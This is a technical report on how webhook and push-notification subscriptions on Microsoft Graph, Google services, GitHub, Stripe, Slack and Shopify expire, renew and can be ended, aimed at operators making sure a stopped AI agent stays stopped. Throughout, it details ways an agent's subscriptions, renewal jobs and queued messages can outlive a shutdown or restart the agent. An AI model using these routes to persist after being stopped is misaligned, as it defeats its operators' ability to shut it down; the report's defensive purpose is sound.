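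Graph's list of subscriptions can look empty when it isn't. Prioste (2022), in *Graph Api Subscription List Empty*, kept getting an empty list even though Graph returned a subscription when it was requested by its identifier. Another developer replied that Graph splits the list into pages, and that around 30 empty pages may come before the first subscription. An administrator who reads only the first page could wrongly conclude that an agent has left no subscriptions behind.

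The list may also omit some of the broadest subscriptions. Subscription.Read.All works only for an app acting for a signed-in user, and Microsoft's table of permissions for listing marks certain subscriptions as unavailable to such apps, including those to all chat messages and all call records in an organisation. Ingo2021atMS (2021), in *graph api*, signed in as an administrator and got a list of subscriptions from all users and apps, but didn't say whether it included any of those marked unavailable.

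Deleting a subscription takes a DELETE request with its identifier, and the app needs permission to read the data concerned. Microsoft's instructions for deletion don mention any special power for administrators equivalent to the Global Administrator's view. Ingo2021atMS tried to read, update and delete individual subscriptions from the list, but succeeded only with those that the administrator's own account had created. For one of the others, Graph returned "Access is denied". A Microsoft employee responded by citing the rules for listing, and Ingo2021atMS replied that these didn't help with a single subscription.

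That test is five years old, but its result is consistent with a rule in SharePoint, a related Microsoft product that stores an organisation's documents and lists. SharePoint has a separate interface for subscriptions, and Microsoft says that only the app that created a subscription there can delete it.

An administrator who finds an unwanted subscription from another company's app can ask that company to delete it. If the company doesn't respond, she can withdraw the app's permission, which should stop the notifications and make renewals fail, and wait for the subscription to expire. This could take another 29 days for a OneDrive subscription renewed that morning, and she has to keep the permission withdrawn until then.

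## How do subscriptions expire and renew on Google Drive, Gmail and other Google services?

Google has no single subscription system like Microsoft Graph's. Drive and Calendar send notifications through channels, Gmail has its own watch on each mailbox, and a newer interface called the Workspace Events API covers Google Chat, Google Meet and, since 2025, Drive as well. Their limits differ, and so do their methods of renewal:

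| Subscription | Maximum lifetime | How a program renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Drive channel for one file | 1 day | Creates a new channel |
| Drive channel for the change log | 7 days | Creates a new channel |
| Gmail watch | 7 days | Repeats the watch call |
| Workspace Events, without the changed data | 7 days | Updates the expiry time |
| Workspace Events, with the changed data | 4 hours, or 24 in some cases | Updates the expiry time |

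None of these Google subscriptions lasts longer than a week, whereas a OneDrive subscription on Microsoft Graph can last 29 days. But Gmail and the Workspace Events API deliver their notifications through Cloud Pub/Sub, which has a separate expiry rule and can hold notifications after the watch expires.

### Drive channels

A Drive channel belongs to one user and covers either a single file or the change log, a running list of changes to the user's files or to a shared drive. A program opens a channel for a file with the files.watch method and one for the change log with changes.watch.

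Google's guide to Drive notifications mentions "internal limits or defaults" on how long these channels can last but gives no figures, and neither *Method: changes.watch* nor *Method: files.watch* gives any. The Drive figures in the table come from Nango, a company that helps developers connect their products to other services. According to Nango, a channel can last up to seven days for the change log and 24 hours for a file, but lasts one hour if the program doesn't request an expiry time.

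Developers' reports are consistent with Nango's figures. One developer, in a question on coderapp.vercel.app, wanted a channel that never expired, because Google's guide says only that a channel "can have" an expiry time. The developer set the lifetime to zero and then to null, and each time Drive granted 3,600 seconds. The sample code in *How to Enable Push Notifications for File Changes in Google Drive* requests 24 hours for a file. Drive returns the actual expiry time when it creates a channel, so an operator doesn't have to rely on any of these sources.

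If an agent's developer forgot to request an expiry time, the one-hour default applies and the channel ends within an hour of its creation. A more careful developer who requested the maximum leaves the operator with up to a week of notifications.

Reducing an agent's permissions may not stop it from opening channels. Both watch methods accept a read-only grant, even one limited to file metadata. If an operator cuts an agent's access to read-only because it has been overwriting documents, the agent's software can still replace its channels, and the notifications may start another program that still has permission to write.

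Shutting down the receiver doesn't seem to end a channel either. When a receiver returns certain server errors, Drive retries the notification, waiting longer each time. It treats most other errors as failed messages. Google's guide doesn't mention closing a channel after repeated failures. Drive won't deliver to an address without a valid security certificate, so an operator who controls the certificate could block notifications by revoking it. The channel would presumably still exist, and a new certificate would let notifications through again.

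### Replacing a channel

A Drive channel keeps working until its own expiry time, even after a program opens a replacement. If a program opens a seven-day channel every day and never closes any, it soon has seven channels open, all reporting the same edit. Nango tells its customers to stop the old channel as soon as they create the new one. After a shutdown, an operator has to wait for the newest channel to expire, even if older ones already have.

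Replacement also makes written records go out of date. On Graph, an operator can still delete a subscription months later using the identifier she noted when she installed the agent. On Drive, that identifier is useless after a week at most, because the agent's software has since opened another channel under a different one. A list of an agent's channels is only useful if the renewing system updates it at every renewal.

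Developers sometimes miss the rule about new identifiers. Pipedream, the company whose Outlook renewals failed in July 2026, gave each replacement Drive channel the same identifier as the old one until it corrected its software in April 2024. User-1 (2024) quoted the correction on Pipedream's forum. Drive can reject a repeated identifier as "not unique", according to a bug report reproduced in Lightrun's *Cannot stop watching a channel*, so at least some of these renewals probably failed.

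### Stopping a channel early

To stop a channel, a program must supply the identifier it chose for the channel and the one Drive assigned to the watched file or change log. Drive returns the second identifier when it creates the channel. If a person's account created the channel, only that person can stop it, but any user of the same client can stop a channel created by a service account, which belongs to a piece of software.

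Suppose Anna's AI assistant opened a channel while signed in as her. Her company's IT administrator cannot stop the channel by signing in to the assistant with their own account, and Google's guide mentions no exception for administrators. If the assistant had used a service account, the administrator could stop the channel through the same client with both identifiers.

She can't get them from Drive. Google's list of every method in the Drive interface includes methods to list a file's comments, permissions and past versions, but the only method for channels stops them. Drive's interface has no equivalent of the list that Graph gives a Global Administrator, so she cannot use it to see which outside apps are watching an employee's files.

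In a 2016 comment on the bug report, a developer named jessetane asked what happens if a program fails to save Drive's identifier: "are you just stuck getting events until you hit the expiration time?" The developer may still be able to stop the events, because Drive includes both identifiers in the headers of every notification, including the one it sends when it opens the channel. Someone who controls the receiver can look for them in its logs or, if there are no logs, edit a watched file and read them from the notification that follows. The identifiers must be copied exactly. The bug report's sample code creates a channel called "my-chanel" but tries to stop "my-channel", and Drive returns an error saying it can't find the channel.

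This doesn't work if the notifications go to a server that she doesn't control. She could withdraw the app's permission to use Drive, but Google's guide doesn't say whether this closes a channel that is already open. She can then count only on expiry. If nobody replaces the channel, it expires within a day if it watches a file and within a week if it watches the change log.

Even then, the operator has no direct way to confirm that the channel has closed. *Google Drive webhooks only send the initial sync, never update* describes a channel that had worked perfectly and then went quiet. New channels sent only their opening message, although polling showed that files were changing. The developer asked whether Google could silently drop a subscription and whether there was any way to check. Drive lists no method that reports a channel's status. A quiet channel may have closed, or it may be faulty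 and start working again before it expires, so the operator should rely on the expiry time.

### Calendar channels

Calendar's channels follow the same rules as Drive's for replacement and for who may stop them, according to Google's *Get push notifications*. A program can watch a calendar's events or access rules, a user's list of calendars, or the user's settings. The guide doesn't give a maximum lifetime, so an operator has to rely on each channel's expiry time.

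Calendar's notifications contain less information than Drive's. A Drive notification can indicate that someone changed a file's contents or permissions. Calendar sends the same word, "exists", whether someone has created, changed or deleted an event. If a receiver has lost its permission to read the calendar, the notification therefore shows only that something happened. That is enough to trigger an action that doesn't depend on the details, such as starting an agent.

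### Gmail's two layers

Before Gmail can send notifications through Cloud Pub/Sub, a developer has to set up the route:

1. The developer creates a topic in a Google Cloud project, the area in which a company manages its Google software.
2. The developer creates a Pub/Sub subscription to the topic and chooses whether Pub/Sub pushes messages to a webhook or the receiver pulls them.
3. The developer gives Gmail permission to publish to the topic.
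4. A program calls Gmail's watch method for a mailbox and names the topic.

The watch and the Pub/Sub subscription can end at different times. Renewing the seven-day watch daily, as Google advises, leaves a margin for failed renewals, but the watch then normally has at least six days left when the renewing system stops. As with Drive, the program needs only a read-only grant.

A Gmail watch is easier to stop than a Drive channel because Gmail doesn't return an identifier that a program has to keep. After a program with permission calls the stop method for the mailbox, Google expects new notifications to end within a few minutes.

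Renewing a Gmail watch can restart an agent that an operator has stopped. According to Google, a successful watch call should immediately send a notification to the topic. Suppose the operator overlooks a scheduled job that renews the agent's watch every morning, and the receiver starts the agent whenever a notification arrives. The agent would start again the next morning, even if no mail arrived overnight.

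Google also warns developers about notification loops. If a script labels a message in response to each notification, the new label changes the mailbox and can cause another notification. A script that doesn't filter out its own changes could keep triggering itself until the watch ends. Gmail sends at most one notification per second for each user and drops the rest, which slows such a loop but doesn't stop it.

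The extra layer gives some operators a quicker way to cut off notifications. Google's *Method: users.watch* requires the topic to be in the same Google Cloud project as the program that calls the method. Without signing in as the mailbox's owner, an administrator of that project can delete the Pub/Sub subscription or withdraw Gmail's permission to publish. This helps a company that built its own agent. If the company bought the Gmail connection from a vendor, the topic is probably in the vendor's project, where the company can't reach it.

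### When the Pub/Sub subscription expires

By default, Pub/Sub deletes a subscription after 31 days of inactivity, according to Google Cloud's *Subscription properties*. An open connection from the receiver, an active pull, a successful push or a change to the subscription's settings restarts the 31 days. The owner can shorten the period to as little as one day or set the subscription never to expire.

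The expiry period can't be shorter than the time Pub/Sub stores undelivered messages, which is seven days by default. An owner who wants the subscription to expire after one idle day, the shortest setting, also has to reduce the storage time to a day or less.

A program renews a Gmail watch by asking Gmail for more time. Nobody has to ask for a Pub/Sub subscription to continue, because using it is enough. The two layers therefore respond differently when an operator stops part of the system (the last column assumes the default settings):

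| What the operator stops | Gmail watch | Pub/Sub subscription |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver only | Continues as long as something renews it | Expires after 31 days of inactivity |
| The renewing system only | Lapses within 7 days | Continues while the receiver keeps a connection open |
| Both | Lapses within 7 days | Expires after 31 days of inactivity |

If the operator stops only the renewing system, what happens to the Pub/Sub subscription depends on the delivery method. With push, successful deliveries count as activity, but notifications stop once the watch lapses, so the subscription should expire 31 days after the last one unless the topic carries other messages. A pull receiver can keep its subscription alive indefinitely by staying connected, even if the topic is empty. This does no harm in itself, but if any program in the project later starts a new watch on that topic, the old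 receiver will get its notifications immediately.

### Notifications waiting in Pub/Sub

Pub/Sub keeps trying to deliver a message until the receiver acknowledges it or the storage time runs out. The storage time is a week by default, and the owner can extend it to 31 days. Graph stops trying to deliver a notification after four hours.

Suppose a program renews a Gmail watch at noon on a Monday, and an operator then stops both the renewing system and the receiver. The watch expires at noon the following Monday, but a notification for mail that arrived a minute earlier can stay in Pub/Sub for another seven days. If somebody restarts the receiver's machine on the thirteenth day, the receiver gets that notification and may act on it, almost a week after the watch expired.

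Deleting the Pub/Sub subscription avoids this. According to Google Cloud's *Subscription overview*, a new subscription starts with no waiting messages, even if it has the same name as the deleted one. But a topic can have several subscriptions, each delivering the topic's messages to its own receiver, so an operator has to delete them all. The topic may also store messages itself, which would let a later subscription replay old ones.

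Some messages may have moved to a dead-letter topic, if the owner of the Pub/Sub subscription set one up. Pub/Sub transfers a message there after a fixed number of failed deliveries, between 5 and 100. This topic can be in a different project. If another program reads from it, shutting down the original receiver sends the notifications to that program instead.

### The Workspace Events API

The Workspace Events API reports events such as a new message in a Google Chat space, the end of a Google Meet recording or an edit to a Drive file. Each subscription covers one item, for example one Chat space or one shared drive. The notifications go to a Pub/Sub topic, so everything above about idle subscriptions and waiting messages also applies.

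According to Google, a subscription's maximum lifetime depends on what its notifications contain. It can last up to seven days if they only name the item that changed, or up to four hours if they include the data itself, such as the text of a chat message. The four-hour limit rises to 24 hours if the app uses domain-wide delegation, which lets an administrator authorise an app to act for any user in the organisation without asking each user.

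Microsoft makes a similar distinction for Outlook mail. A short term makes sense for notifications that include data, because private messages could go to an unattended receiver until the subscription expires. The exception for domain-wide delegation is less helpful to someone planning a shutdown, because an app that can act for everyone in a company gets six times as long as an app that acts for one person.

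Google added Drive to this interface in July 2025. The announcement, reproduced in Devicebase's *Google Drive Events API now available in Developer Public Preview* (2025), describes the new method as more reliable than files.watch and changes.watch. The new method also corrects several weaknesses of Drive channels. A program can extend a subscription under the same name, and can list, inspect and delete subscriptions.

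To renew a subscription for the maximum time, a program sets its lifetime to zero in the Workspace Events API. (The developer with the Drive channel got one hour by using zero.) Google's sample code for renewal works only with the client that created the subscription, so another company's software shouldn't be able to take over the renewals by running that code under its own client.

AI agents can already follow ready-made instructions for these subscriptions. skills.sh's *Watch for Drive Changes* is a short recipe that an agent can load to watch a Drive file or folder through a command-line tool. It covers creating and listing subscriptions, and renewing them before they expire. The sample command requests the changed data, which limits each subscription to four hours unless the app has domain-wide delegation. If the agent renews the subscription itself, as the recipe suggests, the subscription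 should end within four hours of the agent being stopped. A Drive channel on the change log could last a week after the agent is stopped.

Taking away an agent's access to files doesn't end its subscription. According to Google, if a program watches a folder containing files its user can't see, the subscription stays active but sends no events about those files. So if an operator removed the user's access to everything in a folder, the events would stop but the subscription would continue. The events would presumably resume if someone restored access before the subscription expired.

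### Reminders, suspension and deletion

The Workspace Events API sends lifecycle notifications to every subscription by default, whereas on Graph a program must supply an address to receive them. Google sends reminders 12 hours and one hour before a subscription expires. A four-hour subscription can receive only the second. As on Graph, a program can renew the subscription in response to these notifications instead of using a timer.

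Google sends another message when the subscription expires, so an operator who can read the Pub/Sub topic can confirm the lapse. Drive channels don't provide this confirmation and, in Yan's experience, neither do Outlook subscriptions. But Google tells developers to respond to the message by creating another subscription. If the agent's receiver is still running and does so, the gap may last only a few seconds.

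When an error occurs, Google suspends the subscription, and no events arrive until someone corrects the problem and reactivates it. The suspension notice gives a reason. Google's example, ENDPOINT_PERMISSION_DENIED, suggests that delivery to the topic failed because the permission to publish was missing. Google permanently deletes an expired subscription, and no program can renew or reactivate it.

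An operator in a hurry could mistake a suspension for a shutdown. Suppose she withdraws the permission to publish to the agent's topic. Events stop, and the subscription probably shows as suspended. A week later, a colleague restores the permission while repairing another integration. If the subscription has expired by then, nothing happens. If some program has kept extending it, or if Google permits renewal during a suspension (its guide to lifecycle events doesn't say), one reactivation request would bring it back with the same name and event list. Deleting the subscription as well as withdrawing the permission prevents this, though a program that still holds a grant could create a new one.

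## What ends a subscription on platforms that set no expiry date?

Subscriptions on GitHub, Stripe, Slack and Shopify have no expiry date, so they don't need to be renewed. (On these platforms, people often use "webhook" to mean either the subscription or the address that receives its notifications.) Someone can always remove a subscription by hand. Depending on the platform, it may also end because the receiver keeps failing or because a user withdraws the app's permission.

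### The stopped agent's GitHub webhook

Suppose the agent that its operator stopped at noon on Monday also looked after a code repository on GitHub, where a webhook notified it of every new issue (a bug report or request). If nobody renews the agent's Outlook, Gmail and Drive subscriptions, they will have lapsed by noon the following Monday, but the GitHub webhook will still exist. GitHub's record of a webhook includes its creation date and whether it is active, but has no field for an expiry date.

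If the receiver was part of the stopped process, every notification GitHub sends to it will fail. GitHub waits 10 seconds for a response, records a failure and doesn't resend the notification automatically, according to its *Handling failed webhook deliveries*. Its instructions don't give a number of failures after which it would disable the webhook, so each new issue produces another failed delivery. These failures do no harm until something at that address starts to answer. If a colleague restarts the process months later, the next issue will reach the agent without anyone having to set up the webhook again.

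A restarted agent may also receive some older notifications. GitHub lets an administrator resend anything from the past three days and suggests that developers write a scheduled script to find and resend failed deliveries (*Redelivering webhooks*). If the operator's team runs such a script and somebody restarts the agent on Wednesday, it could receive the issues from Monday afternoon.

A receiver on another machine is more dangerous because it could restart the agent, as in the Outlook example. As long as the receiver returns success codes, GitHub has no reason to treat the webhook as abandoned, even if the person who set it up left the company years ago.

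The operator has to end the subscription herself. According to GitHub's *Disabling webhooks*, a repository's owner or administrator can deactivate a webhook, which is reversible, or delete it permanently. Some agents run as a GitHub App, an integration with a single webhook of its own. Only the app's owner or managers the owner has appointed can deactivate that webhook, and nobody can delete it. A customer who got the agent from a vendor would have to ask the vendor to deactivate it.

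### How much failure is enough

Other platforms do give up on a receiver that keeps failing, but their thresholds vary widely.

Stripe, which processes payments, retries each notification for up to three days. It disables the webhook if the receiver has been silent or returning errors for "several days", but doesn't give an exact number.

Slack, the workplace chat service, expects an answer within three seconds and retries a failed notification three times, the last time after five minutes. According to Slack's *The Events API*, it temporarily disables an app's subscriptions if more than 95% of delivery attempts fail within 60 minutes, but it does not automatically disable those of an app that receives fewer than 1,000 events an hour. An agent that follows a few channels for one team would rarely receive that many, so for most such agents Slack works like GitHub and keeps the subscription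 even if the receiver has been dead for years.

Even a busy app can fail for a long time before Slack cuts off its events. Tightknit, whose app passed the 1,000-event mark, published the explanation it received after its own cutoff. According to that explanation, its server had been returning errors at a fairly high rate for at least a week before the share of successful deliveries fell below 5%.

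Shopify runs online shops, and outside developers write apps for its merchants to install. Shopify's *Manage webhook subscriptions* describes two kinds of subscription. A developer can list subscriptions in the app's configuration file, which applies them to every shop that installs the app. Shopify recommends this kind and doesn't delete it when deliveries fail. The app can also create a subscription for one shop through Shopify's Admin API. Shopify retries a failed notification eight times over four hours and deletes this second kind of subscription after eight consecutive failures, according to *Deliver webhooks through HTTPS*.

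In theory, this ends a subscription sooner than almost any expiry date on Graph or Google would. If an operator stops the receiver at noon and the shop takes an order at 12:05, the subscription could be deleted soon after 4:00.

All of these rules depend on failed deliveries, so a subscription to a rare event may never trigger them. According to Adobe, its event service disables a subscription only if it attempted at least 10 deliveries in the past 24 hours, more than 80% of them failed, and one has run out of retries. Mysyk explains in *Auto-disabling failed webhooks* that Aurora, which makes software for designing solar installations, requires at least 100 failed attempts within 48 hours.

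That may be what happened to the developer shunten31 in *`app/uninstalled` webhook coming in through wrong route*. After moving an app to a new delivery method, shunten31 found that Shopify was still sending some notifications to an address that no longer existed. The likely cause was an old subscription that nobody had deleted. It covered only removals of the app by merchants, which happen at most occasionally in any one shop, so it had probably had few chances to fail.

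### Ending a subscription by failing on purpose

An operator who controls the receiver but has lost the platform credentials might try to use these rules deliberately. Ishaan_Shettigar describes trying this on Shopify in *Forcing webhook uninstall via 404 not working as expected*. About 100 merchants' shops still had subscriptions that pointed to an old service, and for many of those shops the developer could not find a valid access token to delete the subscriptions. The developer therefore made the old service answer every notification with a 404 error, expecting Shopify to delete them.

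A week later, Shopify had removed the subscriptions for only two or three merchants, although its logs showed seventh and eighth attempts. A Shopify employee called this strange and asked for examples to investigate. Another developer suggested that a single successful delivery resets the count to zero, even if the receiver recovers only briefly. Nobody in the discussion established whether that had happened. An operator therefore can't assume that a Shopify subscription is gone because eight deliveries have failed.

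Ironclad, which sells contract-management software, disables a webhook immediately if the receiver answers with the code 410, which means "gone". If the receiver answers with a 404, Ironclad disables the webhook only after 100 consecutive failures with no success in six days. The 410 response is the closest any of these platforms comes to letting a receiver cancel its own subscription, and it requires no credentials for the platform.

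The type of error can also determine whether a disabled webhook comes back. GitLab's *[Feature flag] Enable `web_hooks_disable_failed`* describes a plan for introducing automatic disabling. Webhooks that failed with codes in the 400s would stay off until somebody re-enabled them, while those that failed with codes in the 500s, which indicate a fault in the receiving server, would return after a pause. A web server commonly gives a code in the 500s when the program behind it has stopped, so under that plan, just killing the agent would tend to disable its webhook only temporarily.

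### What a success code proves

Automatic disabling works only if deliveries fail when the agent is dead, but platforms encourage developers to build receivers that keep accepting events after the agent stops. Stripe tells them to return a success code before doing any complicated work. Slack advises answering at once, putting the event in a queue, and processing it in a separate program. This prevents timeouts, but the success code then comes from a small program that only accepts messages. The agent could have been off for a year, and, as with Pub/Sub, a backlog of events may be waiting when somebody turns it on.

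Shopify recommends that developers use a relay service, either Google's Pub/Sub or Amazon's EventBridge, instead of running their own receiver. A delivery then presumably counts as successful when the relay accepts the message, even if no program ever collects it.

A receiver can return success by accident. Suppose a company closes an old service and redirects its address to the company's home page. Stripe and Shopify count the redirect as a failure, but Slack follows up to two redirects and counts the delivery as successful if the home page returns a success code.

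People may also return a success code deliberately to stop the retries. Stripe advises users who want it to stop resending a particular message to return the code 200, which signals success, "even if you don't want the message". For a webhook that is no longer in use, Stripe advises removing it from the account's settings. If an operator instead returns 200 for every message, because that is the quickest way to clear the error log, Stripe will never disable the webhook.

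### Removing the app or its grant

Withdrawing the agent's permission is more reliable on most of these platforms, because it doesn't depend on how the receiver behaves.

On Slack, when a user uninstalls an app or someone revokes its tokens, events for that user stop immediately. If two people have authorised the same app and both can see a channel, Slack sends the app one copy of each event in that channel for both of them. If one person's permission were removed, the app would therefore still receive that channel's events through the other.

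On GitHub, an organisation can remove an OAuth app's access. According to GitHub's *About OAuth app access restrictions*, this disables the webhooks that the app created but doesn't delete them, and they resume if the organisation approves the app again. When an organisation first sets up access restrictions, this doesn't affect webhooks that users created. A webhook that an agent registered with a person's own access token might well count as user-created, so an operator should also check the repository's settings.

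The evidence is mixed on whether uninstalling a Shopify app ends its subscriptions. In reply to Rahul_Rakesh's *Do I need to delete webhook subscription manually after uninstalled app?*, someone apparently on Shopify's staff wrote that "we automatically delete all webhook subscriptions" when a merchant uninstalls an app. But a developer in the discussion about the 404 errors described old subscriptions that were still failing after merchants had uninstalled an app, because the developer had discarded the tokens without first deleting the subscriptions. Merchants can also create webhooks in Shopify's settings. These are separate from any app, so uninstalling an app presumably leaves them in place.

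On Stripe, there may be no separate grant to remove. An account owner can register a webhook from the dashboard or with the account's own secret key, and Stripe doesn't say in its instructions that removing the key ends the webhook.

| Platform | Expiry date | Ended by failed delivery | Ended by removal of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | None | No rule for this | Disabled but not deleted, if an organisation removes an OAuth app's access |
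| Stripe | None | Disabled after "several days" | Not specified |
| Slack | None | Temporarily disabled if over 95% of attempts fail within an hour, but only for apps with at least 1,000 events an hour | Events for that user stop at once |
| Shopify, set in the app's configuration file | None | No | Deleted when the merchant uninstalls the app, according to a forum reply |
| Shopify, created through the Admin API | None | Deleted after eight consecutive failures | The same, though one developer's experience suggests otherwise |

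### Two kinds of silence

An expiry date ends a subscription when the renewing system stops renewing it, while automatic disabling ends one when the receiver stops responding. Which mechanism helps an operator depends on whether her shutdown stopped the renewing system or the receiver.

Suppose an operator stops an agent and the timer that renewed its subscriptions, but overlooks a receiver on another machine. The Gmail watch lapses within a week, even if the receiver still answers, but a Stripe webhook to the same receiver continues indefinitely. If the receiver was instead part of the agent and a third company handles renewals, the company keeps the Gmail watch going, while Stripe stops sending events to the dead receiver after some days. A platform that both set an expiry date and dropped unresponsive receivers would end the subscription in either case. WebSub comes close, since its hubs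 set an expiry date and require an answer from the receiver before they accept a renewal.

Expiry also suits shutdown better because it ends a subscription on time even if the subscribed event never occurs, and because it tends to attract less attention. Shopify emails a warning to the app's developer before it deletes a failing subscription, and Slack sends an email when it disables an app's events. The person who receives these emails is the one most likely to repair the receiver, and may not know that the operator meant it to stay off. On Slack and Stripe, that person can re-enable the subscription manually.

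### Why platforms chose failure over expiry

Companies that explain why they disable subscriptions automatically mostly say that useless deliveries waste resources. Orange Logic, which sells software for managing media files, used to keep sending notifications long after they had begun to fail, according to its *Automatically deactivate webhook subscriptions after repeated failures*. Because this could strain its systems, it now deactivates a subscription after seven days of repeated failure. Mysyk gives the same reason for Aurora's rule. GitLab, however, worried that disabling webhooks would break its users' work and that users "might not know what to do".

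GitHub, Stripe, Slack and Shopify don't explain in their guides why they set no expiry date. Convenience is a likely reason, because with an expiry date every developer would need a system for renewing subscriptions, and a shop whose renewal failed would stop receiving notifications about its orders. The platforms also have less to gain from expiry than Google's hub did, where the aim was to clear out "garbage subscriptions", because automatic disabling already removes many of the receivers that waste resources through failures and retries. A forgotten receiver that answers every message on the first attempt uses no more of a platform's resources than one still in use.

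## How long does a subscription outlive the system that renews it, and what do shorter lifetimes cost?

When an operator relies on expiry, a subscription can last for up to the platform's maximum lifetime after she stops the system that renews it. How long it lasts within that limit depends on when the system last renewed it.

### The remaining lifetime

Let L be the term that each renewal restores and r the time between renewals. If the system stops at a time u after its last renewal, the subscription has L − u left. Since u is never more than r, the remaining lifetime lies between L − r and L. If the stop comes at a random moment, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to r, so it averages r/2. The average remaining lifetime is therefore

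L − r/2

| Subscription | L | r | Remaining lifetime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail watch, daily renewal | 7 days | 1 day | 6 to 7 days | 6.5 days |
| Gmail watch, renewal every three days | 7 days | 3 days | 4 to 7 days | 5.5 days |
| Gmail watch, renewal only at expiry | 7 days | 7 days | 0 to 7 days | 3.5 days |
| Graph, presence | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 15 to 60 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
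| Graph, OneDrive, renewal at half-term | 29.4 days | 14.7 days | 14.7 to 29.4 days | 22 days |
| Workspace Events, with the changed data | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 to 4 hours | 3 hours |

The timing of real stops isn't quite random. If a scheduled job renews a Gmail watch at 5:00 every morning and the operator stops the job at 15:00, the watch always has 6 days and 14 hours left.

The formula also assumes that every renewal succeeds and restores the full term. That is fair for the Workspace Events API, since the renewal example in Google's guide requests the maximum. On Graph, the program sets a new expiry date at each renewal, but the subscription may get a shorter term than requested, as Nemeth found. On Drive, L is the term of the newest channel.

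An operator who can look up the expiry time doesn't need the formula. Graph and the Workspace Events API both return the expiry time of an existing subscription. Gmail apparently doesn't, since Google's list of Gmail methods includes one to start or renew a watch and one to stop it, but none to inspect it. Calling the watch method again would return an expiry time, but would also renew the watch for another seven days.

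The Workspace Events API also makes the date easier to establish by limiting the number of subscriptions. According to Google's *REST Resource*, each user can authorise an app to hold only one subscription per item, and a second request returns an error. An agent that creates a new subscription every time it starts therefore can't leave duplicates behind, whereas Wei's experience suggests it could on Graph.

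### Renewing early

Renewing early gives developers time to retry several times if an attempt fails. Nylas recommends renewing a seven-day Graph subscription every day for this reason. In *Microsoft Graph webhook subscriptions stop working*, Hernandez (2026) asked why a Teams app repeatedly stopped receiving notifications, and a moderator suggested renewing when about half the lifetime had passed.

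The margin this creates is L − r, which is also the shortest time the subscription can remain active after a shutdown. A developer whose renewal job breaks on a Friday night wants that margin to last until Monday. An operator who stops the job on purpose has to wait through the same margin, because the platform receives no renewals in either case. OpenClaw renews a Gmail watch every 12 hours by default, which gives strong protection against missed mail notifications but leaves the watch active for an average of 6.75 days after renewals stop, out of a possible seven.

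Renewing later shortens the wait for expiry but gives up the safety margin. A shorter term works better. A seven-day subscription renewed at the last moment has no margin and outlives the system that renews it by 3.5 days on average. A two-day subscription renewed daily has a full day's margin and outlives the system by 1.5 days on average, but it requires seven times as many renewals.

The renewal schedule alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a subscription will last. In *How to Set Up Alerts for Issue Detection in Google Calendar Sync?*, a Pipedream customer says Pipedream renews Calendar channels every 22 hours and 48 minutes. If Pipedream requests one-day channels, a channel has between 1 hour 12 minutes and 24 hours left when Pipedream stops running. If it accepts Calendar's default term, which Google's *Events* gives as 604,800 seconds (seven days), the channel has at least six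 days left.

Nylas also says that Graph repeats the receiver check at every renewal, so the receiver must return a token within 10 seconds each time. Microsoft's instructions describe this check for new subscriptions but don't mention it for ordinary renewals. If Nylas is right, turning off the receiver would block renewals even while the renewing system kept trying, so the wait for expiry could begin at that point. An operator could find out by turning off a test receiver and trying to renew its subscription. Until then, it is safer to assume that renewals succeed without the receiver.

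### Asking for a shorter term

Graph, Drive, Calendar and the Workspace Events API all let the subscribing program request less than the maximum:

- On Graph, a OneDrive subscription could last a day instead of a month, or as little as 45 minutes.
- On Drive, the program can request an expiry time earlier than Drive's own limit.
- On Calendar, the program can set the lifetime in seconds.
- In the Workspace Events API, it can set either a duration or an end date. Google doesn't state a minimum.

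Gmail does not let developers choose when a watch expires. Google's definition of a watch request includes a topic and a filter for mail labels, but no field for an expiry time. A developer who wanted a one-day watch could schedule a stop call for the next day, but that requires a program that is still running and still has permission, which expiry does not.

Where the length of a subscription can be chosen, the subscribing program chooses it again at every renewal. An agent's developer may set a one-hour term, but a later version of the software can request the maximum. A short requested term protects an operator against subscriptions left behind by software that has stopped, but it doesn't restrain software that is still running.

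Only the platform's maximum lifetime limits how long a subscription can outlive the system that renews it. A developer can lower that maximum for a subscription to Outlook mail or Google Chat by including the changed data in its notifications. But the receiver then also gets the text of private messages, so this is a poor choice for an operator who worries about what the receiver might do.

### What 10,000 subscriptions cost

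Suppose a company's agents hold 10,000 subscriptions, the most that Microsoft allows one organisation for most Teams data. The number of renewals per day is 10,000 divided by r in days. In the table below, the software renews each subscription halfway through its term and spreads the renewals evenly over the day. The last column compares the rate of renewals with the platform's limit on how fast one app or project may send such requests.

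| Subscription | Term | Renewals per day | Average remaining lifetime | Share of rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, Outlook mail | 7 days | 2,857 | 5.25 days | 0.1% |
| Graph, Outlook mail | 1 day | 20,000 | 18 hours | 0.9% |
| Graph, Outlook mail | 1 hour | 480,000 | 45 minutes | 22% |
| Workspace Events | 7 days | 2,857 | 5.25 days | 0.3% |
| Workspace Events | 4 hours | 120,000 | 3 hours | 14% |
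| Workspace Events | 1 hour | 480,000 | 45 minutes | 56% |
| Drive channel for one file | 1 day | 20,000 | 18 hours | 0.1% |
| Drive channel for one file | 1 hour | 480,000 | 45 minutes | 3% |

Halving the term halves the average wait and doubles the number of renewals. Shortening the Outlook subscriptions from seven days to one adds 17,143 requests a day, and shortening them to one hour adds 477,143. Both loads fit within Microsoft's limit, which lets an app create, change or delete 500 subscriptions every 20 seconds in a single organisation. At that rate, the app could renew all 10,000 in under seven minutes.

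The comparison also overstates the extra work on Graph. A program that refreshed the access token behind each of the 10,000 subscriptions about once an hour, before the token expired, would send 240,000 requests a day. Renewing a subscription also refreshes its token, so a one-hour term with renewals every 30 minutes would only double that number.

The Workspace Events API has tighter limits. Google's *Usage limits* allows a project 600 subscription changes per minute, so renewing 10,000 subscriptions takes almost 17 minutes. If each is renewed halfway through its term, a term below about 33 minutes would exceed the limit. Each user is also limited to 100 changes per minute. If one employee's account authorised all 10,000 subscriptions, renewing them every two hours would use 83% of that user's limit.

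Gmail fixes the term of a watch, so renewing more often than daily uses more quota and makes the watch last longer after renewals stop. Each watch call uses 100 of Google's quota units, so renewing 10,000 mailboxes daily takes a million units a day, well below the 80 million at which Google starts charging.

Money is unlikely to be an obstacle on Drive either. From April 2027, Google will charge for Drive API requests above a daily allowance, but only for projects that enrol in a paid tier. The allowance for the group of methods that includes opening a channel is 4 million successful requests, shared among all projects on the same billing account. The 480,000 new channels a day in the last row would use 12% of it. Stopping each old channel takes another request, which counts against a separate, larger allowance.

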